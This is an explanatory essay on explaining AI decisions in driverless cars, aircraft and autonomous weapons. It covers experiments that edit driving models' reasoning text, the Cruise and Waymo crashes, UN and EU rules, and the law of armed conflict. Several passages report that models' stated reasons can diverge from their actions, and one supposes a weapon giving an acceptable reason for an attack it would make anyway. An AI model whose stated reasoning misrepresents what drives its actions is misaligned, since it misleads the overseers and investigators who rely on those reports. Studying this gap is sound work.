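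The researchers then turned up each of the features that had responded most. If a feature passes information about a red light to the part of the network that plans braking, turning it up should make the car brake harder. The effect went in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation between how strongly a feature responded to an edit and how much it affected braking was 0.172, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. The study also found that turning up a single feature can change the planned path smoothly, but the features that respond to a red light are a poor guide to why the car stops. The information may be spread over so many features that none has much effect alone.

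Much of the information in the features came from inputs other than the camera. The planner also receives the intended route and the car's recent motion, and these two inputs alone accounted for 67% of the variation in the features. The features predicted the intended direction (left, right or straight) with 98.3% accuracy, which is less impressive because the planner receives that direction as an input.

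The study also used the features to correct the planner's choice among its 50 candidate paths. The average distance from the recorded human path fell by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres. A control that used the layer's raw values achieved 80% of that improvement, so the readable features added about one centimetre. The researchers tested everything on recordings, so the chosen path could not affect what the camera recorded next.

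### Reasons in words

A vision-language-action model gives explanations in sentences, which passengers can read without understanding the model's internal features. The model writes this text before it produces the trajectory, so researchers can change the text and check whether the trajectory changes.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, edited the reasoning text of four driving models and measured how far each model's planned path moved. In some edits, another language model rewrote the driving decision, changing "nudge left" around a stopped truck to "nudge right". In others, the researchers deleted the text. As a control, they replaced it with a paraphrase that kept the meaning and subtracted any change this caused. For scale, they also measured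 how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

| Model | Path shift, text deleted (m) | Path shift, decision rewritten (m) | Path shift, cameras blanked (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

The figures are averages over the whole path. AutoVLA and ORION drove on one set of 799 scenes, and the two Alpamayo models on a different set of 349. For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Deletion had a larger effect, possibly because the models seldom or never see an empty space there in training and were reacting to something unfamiliar.

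Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning. When the decision in the text changed, its path moved by 0.64 metres on average, about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras, and the end of the path moved by 2.09 metres. Deleting the text changed the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did. Text that contradicts the images can therefore shift this model's path somewhat, but the model seems to depend very little on the text it normally writes. It can get the same information from the camera images, which affect the trajectory through a separate route.

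An endpoint shift of 2.09 metres is small for edits that can turn "stop" into "go". In the 6.4 seconds of an Alpamayo plan, a car at 50 km/h travels about 89 metres, while one that brakes from that speed at 4 metres per second squared stops after about 24. If a false instruction to stop made the model plan such a stop in one scene out of 31 and had no effect in the rest, the endpoint would shift by about 2.1 metres on average.

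Comparing text edits with blank cameras is somewhat biased against the text, because even a model that took every decision from its sentences would need the cameras to see where the lane goes. Too much influence from the text is also undesirable. The edited sentences were false, and it is better for a car to ignore a false statement that the way is clear than to follow it and drive into a truck. But the more a model relies on its images to override mistaken text, the less its text explains what it does.

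Training can strengthen the connection between a model's stated decision and its path. The released version of Alpamayo-R1 had only learned to imitate examples, while Alpamayo-1.5 also went through reinforcement learning. When Manalu and colleagues inserted a decision from a different scene, the newer model's path moved 0.48 metres, compared with 0.07 for the older one. When they negated the decision, it moved 0.60 metres instead of 0.10.

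They also removed objects from the images, as in the pedestrian example. For each model, they used image-editing software to erase the object that its text gave as a reason, along with the object's shadow and reflections. They did this for 157 objects in Alpamayo-1.5's scenes and 268 in those of two other models, and threw out edits that left visible traces. The new text never treated the missing object as present, so the sentences depend on what the cameras show. But the new path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated decision changed from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed about the same.

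### Left, right and where the path ends

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited text describes the model's own path. They took scenes in which the text gave a definite direction, left or right, and compared it with the side on which the planned path ended.

| Model | Scenes where path and text agreed | Share | Median distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
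| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |

The Alpamayo results look like chance, but the endpoint is a poor measure of a small manoeuvre. A car that nudges right to pass a parked truck and then returns to its lane may finish on either side of where it started. Bends in the road also shift the endpoint. On a gentle bend with a radius of one kilometre, a car at 50 km/h ends about 4 metres to one side of its original heading after 6.4 seconds. If the road bends left and the car nudges 1 metre to the right, it still ends about 3 metres to the left, and a count based on the original heading would record a contradiction.

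Bends alone cannot explain the result for Alpamayo-1.5. Left and right bends should roughly cancel out over 155 scenes, so if the car stayed a metre to the stated side, the two groups of endpoints would typically be about 2 metres apart. The gap was a centimetre. Either the cars had returned to their lanes by the endpoint or the text had little relation to the path. Measuring the largest sideways movement relative to the lane, instead of the endpoint, would distinguish these possibilities.

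AutoVLA's endpoints were typically 7 metres apart, about two lane widths, so many of its statements probably concerned turns, which an endpoint measures well. Comparing the models therefore partly means comparing turns with nudges.

AutoVLA's results also show that text can match a car's path without having much effect on it. The model's text described its path correctly in 93% of these scenes, but rewriting the text barely changed the path. The model receives a driving instruction as an input, and if the instruction is to turn left, both the text and the path can follow it without either affecting the other. A passenger could rely on such text to know where the car is going, but an investigator could be wrong to treat it as the reason for a turn.

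### One scene and several hundred

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) were more critical of Alpamayo-1.5 in *CausalDriveBench*. When they replaced its reasoning with texts that called for incompatible actions, its path did not change at all under any combination of hidden inputs they tried.

That experiment used a single scene, which the researchers offer as proof that such cases exist. The KAIST figures are averages over hundreds of scenes, and an average shift of 0.64 metres is compatible with no shift in most of them, so a single scene could easily show none. The images also differed, since Manalu and colleagues gave Alpamayo-1.5 recordings in the format it was built for, while *CausalDriveBench* uses nuScenes, an older collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. An unfamiliar image format might reduce or increase the text's influence. The two findings don't contradict each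 other, and the KAIST result is the better guide to how the model usually behaves.

Most of *CausalDriveBench* instead tests whether models understand causes in traffic. It has 7,285 questions about what does, could or could not affect the car. At a junction with a green light, for instance, the car proceeds because of the light, a pedestrian beside the crossing could make it stop, and a van parked out of the way is irrelevant. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37% correctly, while a general-purpose model with the same language component answered 71%. Guessing would achieve about 46%. A score below guessing suggests a cause besides poor understanding. Chembu and colleagues counted unparseable answers as wrong, which may have lowered the score.

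They also found almost no relationship, across 13 models, between answering these questions well and predicting the driver's path accurately (a correlation of −0.1). With only 13 models, a correlation weaker than about 0.55 could plausibly be due to chance, so they could have missed a moderate relationship. But the model that predicted paths best, UniDrive-VLA, with an average error of 0.68 metres, came seventh on the questions.

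### The developers' case for reasoning text

Developers have reasons to keep the text even if it is not a faithful explanation. In NVIDIA's own tests, Alpamayo-R1 planned better in difficult cases with written reasons than without. Training a network to write "slow down for the pedestrian" may help it represent pedestrians better, which would improve its driving even if the sentence did not affect its decisions on the road. The small effect of deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text is consistent with this, though Manalu and colleagues measured how far the path moved, not whether it became worse.

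The text can also help engineers search for faults. Since the sentences changed when objects disappeared, a mention of a pedestrian who isn't there is a useful sign of a perception fault. The lack of a mention is less informative, because a model may respond to a pedestrian without mentioning one.

A developer might also want to use disagreement between text and path as an alarm. With AutoVLA, the alarm would have gone off in 15 of the 202 scenes in which the text gave a direction, few enough for engineers to check each one. With Alpamayo-1.5 and the endpoint measure, it would have gone off in 84 of 155 scenes. Engineers would need a better way to compare a sentence with a path to tell which of those 84 were faults and which were cars that had passed a parked truck and returned to their lane.

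## Who needs an explanation on the road and in the air, and what the rules require

An engineer who doubts a car's stated reason can edit the scene and run the software again. A passenger cannot, and neither can someone the car has hit, so an explanation that helps the engineer may mislead them. McDermid and colleagues start from the person asking. They list eight groups, including end users, regulators, accident investigators, insurers and courts. They also list six purposes that an explanation can serve, such as deciding whether to trust an output, challenging it, or checking that a system complies with the law. The explanation may have to come before, during or after the event. For a driverless car, this gives roughly the following:

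| Who asks | What they want to know | What would help | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Which faults remain | Patterns across the whole model, and the training examples behind a failure | Before release |
| Passenger or standby driver | Whether to do anything | A warning or a few words | Within a second or two |
| Investigator | What caused this crash and whether it could recur | A reconstruction, with reruns on altered inputs | Weeks or months later |
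| Injured person | Who is at fault | What would have prevented the injury, and who decided against it | In time to bring a claim |
| Regulator | Whether to allow the cars on the road | An argument about the whole system, with evidence | Before approval, and again as crashes occur |

Engineers have time to examine a model thoroughly. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) studied a model that helps doctors decide when to take a patient off a ventilator. They argue that when a model has no written requirements, explanation methods can show whether its predictions rest on factors that doctors consider valid. Other explanation methods find the training examples that most affected a prediction, which could help engineers working on driving systems decide which recordings to look at first. Jia and colleagues concluded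 that such methods are valuable in a safety case but not sufficient for one. A model can use all the right factors and still be wrong too often, and only testing shows how often. The factors may also be harder to check in a pedestrian detector, because it starts from pixels rather than from factors that experts have already named.

Someone who may have to take the wheel of a moving car has almost no time to read an explanation. At four words a second, a ten-word sentence takes 2.5 seconds to read, and a car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres in that time. That person therefore needs an alarm and an instruction first, and the reasons later. For a robotaxi passenger without controls, an explanation does little except change how safe they feel. McDermid and colleagues warn that explanations that look more rigorous than they are will create unjustified trust.

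The injured person fits this scheme least well. McDermid and colleagues have a category for people affected by a model they don't use, such as mortgage applicants and hospital patients, but those people usually deal with an expert who has seen the model's output. A pedestrian deals with nobody until after the crash, and a heat map of the camera image would be of little use to them in court.

The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, helps people harmed by a product without requiring an explanation. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity, such as that of an opaque model, makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption.

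### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran her over and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

The car's recordings showed all this, and nobody needed to interpret a model to see it. But regulators depended on Cruise for the recordings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it the video only up to the first stop, which Cruise disputed. Cruise's early written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, left out the dragging. In September 2024, the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports.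 Two months later, in a settlement with federal prosecutors, it admitted filing a false report.

The video could not show why the car had moved off again. Cruise told NHTSA in its November 2023 recall notice that its collision-detection software had wrongly classified the impact as a side impact, and the car was programmed to respond to side impacts by pulling out of traffic. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, added that the woman's feet and lower legs had stayed in view of a side camera. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Exponent also concluded, as an outsider could have from the video, that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact of some kind and would not have driven on without checking.

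Cruise also estimated in the recall notice that, without a fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver by then. At those rates, the chance of driving that far without such a crash is between 61% and 95%, so it's not surprising that road experience hadn't revealed the fault. The estimate relied on Cruise's own data and its judgement of which crashes counted as similar.

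Cruise could explain the car's behaviour because its software stored a label for the type of collision and had a written response to each label. As in Tempe, investigators could use the label to trace the car's action, which they might not have been able to do with an end-to-end model.

### A child outside a school

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact. Using its own model of human reactions, the company estimated that a fully attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour.

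The car's two speeds are measurements that an investigator with its data can check. The figure of 14 is an estimate that depends on assumptions about when an attentive driver would have seen the child and how hard that driver would have braked. If it is right, such a driver would have hit the child with more than five times the energy that the car did, since energy rises with the square of speed.

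It also assumes that the driver would have been going as fast as the Waymo. When NHTSA opened an investigation that month, it asked whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, with children about. A careful driver might have been going 10 mph. To learn why the car was going 17, investigators would have to find out whether the school affected the planner's output at all. They could test this by rerunning the approach with the school and the other children edited out, but they would need Waymo's software as well as its data.

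### What the UN regulations ask for

A UN forum adopted the global regulations on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulations consist of two closely matched texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is mainly for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. The other text, a global technical regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

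Neither text binds manufacturers yet. Governments have six months from the United Nations' (2026) formal notice of 30 July to object to Regulation No. 185, which will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. The global technical regulation takes effect only where countries write it into their own law, and a country that finds it cannot do so must give the reason in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The EU has had its own approval procedure for fully automated vehicles since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

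The UN texts require a car to match a "competent and careful" human driver and to be free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer needs an externally audited safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling hazards throughout a product's life. It must also write a safety case, which either the approval authority or a designated assessor reviews, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report serious incidents. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case, and this monitoring and reporting than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

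When NHTSA published the draft, it listed six groups of provisions, none of them a duty to explain individual driving decisions. Some duties come close to this. The motoring federation FIA notes in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that users must receive clear guidance on how the system works and where its limits are, which is an explanation of the system in general. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, reports after release must include the cause of an incident, which the manufacturer determines.

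Guidance proposed by SAE, a body that writes engineering standards, goes a little further than the regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a manufacturer whose car has a collision during approval testing would have to analyse the root cause and provide an explanation. If the driving system helped to cause the collision, the manufacturer would also have to show what it has changed. But the guidance is meant to interpret the regulations without adding obligations.

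In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety council proposed a rule for cars that begin handing control to the user and then call off the handover. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the car would have to tell the user promptly that it had called off the handover and why. The reason would usually be simple, for example that the user was not paying attention to the road, and ordinary software that monitors the user could supply it without anyone examining the model that drives the car.

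### What a recorder can and cannot settle

The UN rules also require a data recorder. A May 2026 amendment to the global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), specified that images should run from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after it. Such a recording would have covered the whole sequence in Tempe. The seconds after the event matter too, because the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian after the first impact.

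Images of what the car faced don't show why it acted. To investigate that, investigators can feed the recorded sensor readings back into a fixed program, then change one thing at a time. According to a UN paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, models in regulated car safety systems do not learn while on the road, and retraining produces a new version that needs validating again. The model in a crashed car is therefore the same one the developer released, and investigators can rerun it if the developer has kept a copy. They may need more than fourteen seconds of images, however, because a network like Waymo's also uses lidar, radar and earlier readings.

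Japan raised this problem in October 2026 in a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, which listed three concerns about end-to-end models: people have limited insight into their decisions, their behaviour can be difficult to reproduce, and accident investigators may struggle to find the root cause. Japan proposed that the UN group identify the issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules. The same month, the Netherlands suggested that manufacturers run an audited management system for AI, covering data, training, testing and changes to the model, instead of meeting technical requirements for the AI itself. This is close to Kroll's view that outsiders should examine the people and procedures around a model. Such a system would help an auditor find out who approved a data set, but it might not help an investigator explain a particular driving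 decision, such as a left turn.

### A pilot as the audience

The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats explainability as an objective in its own right. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, it defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with the right amount of detail and at the right time. The guidance is not binding, but it sets out what EASA expects to see when developers apply for approval. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on a first set of formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

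The concept paper divides explanations by audience, much as McDermid and colleagues do. Engineers, authorities and accident investigators need one kind, to support development and the analysis of incidents. Developers are expected to identify which of these people need an explanation, choose methods that provide it, and record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour after a flight. The system should also monitor whether its inputs are within the conditions it was designed for, and indicate the level of confidence in its output.

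Pilots and air traffic controllers need the other kind of explanation while they work. For each output, developers have to decide whether the user needs an explanation and, if so, make it clear, relevant and timely. Suppose a neural network finds the runway in a camera image and suggests a correction during landing. At 140 knots, the aircraft covers about 360 metres in five seconds, so a written account of the network's reasoning would come too late. An outline around the area the network identified as the runway would let the pilot compare it with the view through the window at a glance. If the outline is around a taxiway, the pilot knows to ignore the suggestion without having to learn why the network made the mistake.

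The 2024 paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. EASA asks for explanations during flight because a pilot has to decide whether to act on the output. A driverless taxi has no such person on board, so it is fairer to compare these aircraft systems with a car that may ask its user to take over. For such cars, the UN proposals are moving in the same direction as EASA, so aviation is not clearly stricter than road transport about opaque models.

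### Why the EU AI Act does little here

Two provisions of the EU's AI Act of 2024 appear to settle who must be given an explanation. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk AI systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems for a decision that significantly affects them. Someone refused a bank loan could use it to ask what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

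Someone hit by a driverless car could not use the EU AI Act to demand an explanation. Article 2 exempts high-risk AI covered by vehicle and aviation law from nearly all of the Act, including the transparency requirements in Article 13 and the right to an explanation in Article 86. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Article 13's requirements could therefore apply to cars in some form, but only through a later vehicle regulation.

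An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay has little direct effect on cars and aircraft, because those duties were never going to apply to them. But it may leave the Commission with less practical experience when it adapts the requirements for vehicles.

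### Evidence in place of explanations

On the road, regulators have mostly chosen to demand evidence of safety instead of explanations. There is a good case for this, because they can use crash rates, test results and audits to see how often a car fails, whatever kind of model it uses. If developers had to explain every decision, the easiest way to comply would be to generate fluent text, and the tests on Alpamayo-1.5 showed that deleting such text may hardly change the planned path. A regulator who received that text after a crash might be worse informed than one who received none. Technology-neutral rules, which University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) welcomes, also let developers choose a more readable planner, or a less readable one if it hits fewer people.

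The case against this approach is that almost all the evidence comes from the manufacturer, which writes the safety case, chooses many of the tests, collects the data and determines the causes of incidents. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation told NHTSA that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the UN text contemplates. The Alliance has an interest in saying so, because its members would prefer audits and monitoring after release to a review beforehand. Even so, it supported adopting the text, and it raised points that should also worry people who want stricter oversight. The draft did not say whether the independent reviewer of a safety case must come from outside the company, or what qualifications the reviewer needs. Authorities could run their own tests but did not have to. Nobody has yet set a numerical standard for the "competent and careful"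 driver.

Draft guidance on that last point, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they define such a driver, without presuming that any one approach is better. Two companies could then measure their cars against different definitions and both claim to have met the standard. A regulator can at least see and dispute the definition, which it can't do with a neural network's parameters.

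Monitoring after release also has gaps. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in April 2024, it found that Tesla did not know about every crash involving the system. Tesla largely received data on crashes violent enough to set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags go off in only about 18% of the crashes that American police record. Explanation methods would not have filled this gap, because Tesla could not apply them to crashes it did not know about.

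Giving regulators access to the evidence would reduce their dependence on manufacturers more than requiring written explanations, which would help only a little. After the San Francisco crash, regulators most urgently needed the full video, and an automatic duty to hand it over would have prevented weeks of confusion about what the car had done. Finding out why the car did it is harder, and investigators would need the sensor recordings, the exact software release, and somewhere to run it. Carmakers object that wide disclosure endangers trade secrets. The Alliance also warns that in American lawsuits the other side could obtain safety cases and incident reports, though an injured person may want such records to exist mainly for that reason.

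Access helps a regulator most when it can understand what it finds. Cruise's engineers traced the dragging to a wrong label and changed how the software responded after a collision, and NHTSA could follow that reasoning even though it came from the company. With an end-to-end model, the manufacturer may be able to offer only a retrained version and new test results. The regulator would then have to judge whether the fault was gone or had just stopped appearing in the tests.

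## Civilians in armed conflict and the duty to foresee

Carmakers answer to a road safety authority, but no comparable authority licenses weapons. Civilians depend mainly on international humanitarian law (the treaties and customs that govern the conduct of war), and armies mostly apply that law to themselves.

Unlike road safety, the law of armed conflict does not treat every civilian death as a failure. An army may attack a military target even if it expects to kill civilians nearby, provided the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage it anticipates. The law judges commanders by what they could reasonably expect at the time, so a commander may have done nothing unlawful if a bus turns into the street seconds before a well-planned strike. A commander who shells a town at random has broken the law even if every shell happens to hit a soldier. A death toll alone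 cannot show whether an attack was lawful, and a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot weigh the expected harm against the military advantage.

### What each duty demands

Most of the relevant duties are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Many also bind states outside the treaty as customary law. Suppose an army wants to buy a loitering munition, a small drone that circles an area until its sensors find a target and then dives into it. The drone uses a learned model to recognise military trucks.

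| Duty | When it applies | Must someone foresee what the munition will do? | Must someone explain what it did? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review new weapons | Before the army adopts it | Yes, in its expected conditions of use | No, though explaining test failures helps |
| Distinguish military targets from civilians | In every attack | Yes | No |
| Avoid excessive civilian harm | Before and during an attack | Yes, including how many civilians it may hurt | No |
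| Take feasible precautions | Before and during an attack | Yes, to choose the right ones | No |
| Investigate and stop violations | Afterwards | No | Yes, well enough to prevent a repetition and find who was responsible |

Autonomy makes harm to civilians harder to foresee. In a position paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) says that users of such weapons do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. It therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last moment when a person can make the legal judgement. If a munition circles for two hours, the commander has to foresee at activation who will be on the road two hours later. Lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins, but if it began any later, nobody would be able to make that judgement.

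### From military incentives to a breach of the law

*Algorithmic fog of war*, the 2021 article by Kwik and van Engers, begins its legal argument with the incentives armies have to automate. One is speed. According to a theory by the American strategist John Boyd, the side that observes, decides and acts faster wins, so once one army automates part of that cycle, its enemies have to follow. Another incentive is independence from radio links, which the enemy can jam and which work poorly underwater or underground.

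These incentives push automation towards harder tasks, such as classifying and prioritising targets, and into harder places, such as enemy-controlled cities. Those tasks call for learned models, which tend to be opaque. Opacity makes it hard for reviewers to vouch for a weapon, commanders to anticipate its behaviour, and investigators to find the cause of a mistake. Kwik and van Engers conclude that the law does not prohibit opaque AI as such, but that fully opaque weapons are inconsistent with a state's legal obligations.

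Missile defence has the greatest need for speed, and simple written rules already work there, so the need for speed does not by itself lead to learned models. Jamming is a better reason to use them. In Ukraine, it has led both sides to fit some drones with software that steers the last stretch to a target a pilot has already picked. But the ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous just because it can lock on to a target that a person chose, so armies can deal with part of the jamming problem without letting software select targets.

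The predicted move into harder places has happened only in part, and more slowly than the argument implies. According to the ICRC, armies typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and a person supervises almost all of these weapons. Landmines, which the ICRC counts as crude autonomous weapons, are the exception. The ICRC also says these limits are eroding as armies bring AI into targeting, develop swarms and attack a wider range of targets.

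The argument for using learned models on hard tasks is sound for recognising objects but weaker for judging intentions, because nobody can reliably label intentions in the training data.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that opacity weakens both foresight and explanation. Kwik and van Engers ask for less than their conclusion might suggest. A commander needs "a reasonable understanding of how the capability will work in that situation", and knowing how its outputs depend on its inputs would probably be enough. They don't expect the commander to interpret a model while lives are at stake. They want interpretability during development, so that engineers can find weaknesses and pass them on as restrictions. For instance, an army could accept the munition for open country but forbid its use in towns.

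Their example of a failure to pass such knowledge on is the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its designers had not looked hard enough for weaknesses, so the operators did not know about them. A British inquiry into the loss of one aircraft, a Tornado whose two crew members died, found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising a radar-seeking missile were too broad. Those criteria were written rules that engineers could have read at any time, not part of an opaque learned model. The case is therefore good evidence for warning operators about weaknesses, but little evidence that the model itself has to be readable.

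The final step applies only to "fully opaque" weapons, and few weapons would qualify, because a model that its owner can run on altered inputs is at most what Bathaee calls a weak black box. Kwik and van Engers state their conclusion about fully opaque weapons with varying force. In their introduction, they call AI that offers no interpretability inconsistent with the law. In their closing remarks, they first say that "an argument could be made" to that effect, and then that sacrificing all interpretability for performance would clearly break the law.

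### The rockets fired at Zagreb

Kwik and van Engers cite the M-87 Orkan, an unguided Yugoslav rocket, as an example of an indiscriminate weapon. In May 1995, Croatian Serb forces fired Orkans carrying cluster warheads at Zagreb, killing seven people and injuring about 200. In 2007, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Martić, the Croatian Serb leader who had ordered the attack.

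The judges relied on the rocket's technical specifications. The launchers were close to the maximum range of 50 kilometres, at which a rocket could be off by about 1,000 metres in any direction. Its bomblets then scattered over about two hectares. A circle with that 1,000-metre radius covers about 3.1 square kilometres. If a rocket were equally likely to land anywhere in it, the chance of hitting a military building 100 metres square would be about 0.3%. Real rockets land near the centre somewhat more often than this assumes, but nobody could have aimed one at a particular building in a city.

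Any artillery officer could have explained why the Orkan rocket missed, but the explanation did not make the attack lawful. The judges condemned the attack because the rocket's errors were large and known, and they took into account the distance it was fired from and the crowded city it was fired at. Firing the same rocket from closer range at tanks on an empty plain might have been lawful. The case therefore supports a statistical test of a weapon in its setting, but not a requirement of explanation.

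Kwik and van Engers concede that the law does not demand perfect accuracy. No weapon has ever been perfectly accurate, and an isolated malfunction does not make a weapon illegal. Nobody has set a numerical standard of reliability for opaque weapons, and Kwik and van Engers ask governments to consider what it should be.

### Enough accuracy for a particular place

A single number would not be enough to foresee the harm to civilians, because that harm depends on what is around the target. Suppose a munition's model flags 99% of military trucks as targets and wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles.

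| Setting | Military trucks | Civilian vehicles | Military trucks flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share of flagged vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 10 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 10 | About half |
| Desert supply road | 10 | 20 | 9.9 | 0.2 | About 2% |

A commander who knew these figures would have good reason to keep the munition out of the city, and possibly to use it in the desert, without anyone needing to know how the model recognises a truck. This is the core of the case against requiring explanation, and armies already treat shells and bombs in much the same way.

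Lawyers disagree about how much of a weapon's use has to pass this test. *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Salmanowitz, 2018) reports that the US Defense Department and many experts consider an autonomous weapon not unlawful in itself if some of its uses would be lawful. The ICRC requires that an army be able to use the weapon lawfully in all normal or expected circumstances. An army could meet both standards by issuing the munition with a rule against using it in cities, but only if its units follow the rule.

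The comparison with artillery is flawed, however, because a classifier's mistakes do not cluster around a point on the map. Shells that miss mostly land near the target, and firing tables show how far off they are likely to be. A model that wrongly flags one civilian vehicle in a hundred may do so at random, or it may flag every school bus with a roof rack. The law can tolerate errors much more easily when their pattern is known, which helps to reconcile the concession about accuracy with another statement in *Algorithmic fog of war*, that a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably.

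An explanation that revealed the model's reliance on roof racks would let the army retrain it or warn its users. Limits on use can also reduce the harm, even if nobody discovers this reliance. The ICRC noted in 2019 that restricting a weapon's task, area, surroundings and operating time makes its consequences more predictable. If the munition can strike only within a small area that people have just checked for civilians, and only for twenty minutes, a hidden weakness is less likely to cause civilian deaths. The check becomes outdated as soon as people move, so such limits work better on a remote road than in a town.

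Test results are also a weaker guide in war than in traffic, because an enemy can exploit the model's errors. An enemy who discovers that the model ignores trucks under blue tarpaulins will cover its own trucks with them. Civilians who own something the model mistakes for a military truck get no warning. For this and similar reasons, the ICRC calls the operation of autonomous weapons in armed conflict "inherently less reliable". Armies also have far less experience to learn from than Waymo, with its hundreds of millions of miles, and most of what they do learn is secret.

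### Would explanations help soldiers?

The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024) that people overrate explanation in this field. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, so there is nothing opaque to explain, and most of the rest use models simple enough to explain easily. Explanations of the opaque ones mainly help the engineers who design and repair them. They help soldiers less, and may lead them to trust a weapon too much. Wood would put more effort into how people and machines work together.

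The point about weapons without AI agrees with the ICRC's 2019 finding that existing autonomous weapons generally ran on simple rules. The claim about simple models will become outdated if armies put large vision networks into drones. Wood's distinction between engineers and soldiers is the most convincing part, and Kwik and van Engers make nearly the same distinction, though they reach a very different conclusion about the law.

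Salmanowitz expected more from explanation. She wrote when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was funding a large programme on explainable AI. She accepted that explanation would not improve a weapon's ability to tell civilians from soldiers, but argued that operators could see in simulations which cues the weapon used and so learn the limits of that ability. The debate could then be about whether the weapon was accurate enough, rather than whether anyone could predict its behaviour. This is a good argument for explanation during testing, and it does not conflict with Wood's.

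Her more ambitious suggestion was a weapon that attacks only if its explanation meets set criteria. In tests, Alpamayo-1.5's planned path hardly changed when researchers deleted its reasoning. A weapon could likewise produce an acceptable reason for an attack it was going to make anyway. The criteria would protect civilians only if something else checked the stated facts. A second sensor, for example, could confirm that no people were near the truck.

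Another objection to requiring explanation is that soldiers are opaque too, but this does not excuse a commander who fails to foresee what a munition will do. A soldier who fires at an approaching car may be unable to say what made it look threatening, and the law does not demand a description of the soldier's brain. But the soldier has legal duties, so a court can ask whether a reasonable person would have fired. That test cannot be applied to a munition, which has no duties. According to the Pentagon's own manual on the law of war, which Salmanowitz quotes, the law binds persons and not weapons. Soldiers also make different mistakes from one another, while a thousand munitions with the same model share the same weakness.

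### Finding the cause and the person to blame

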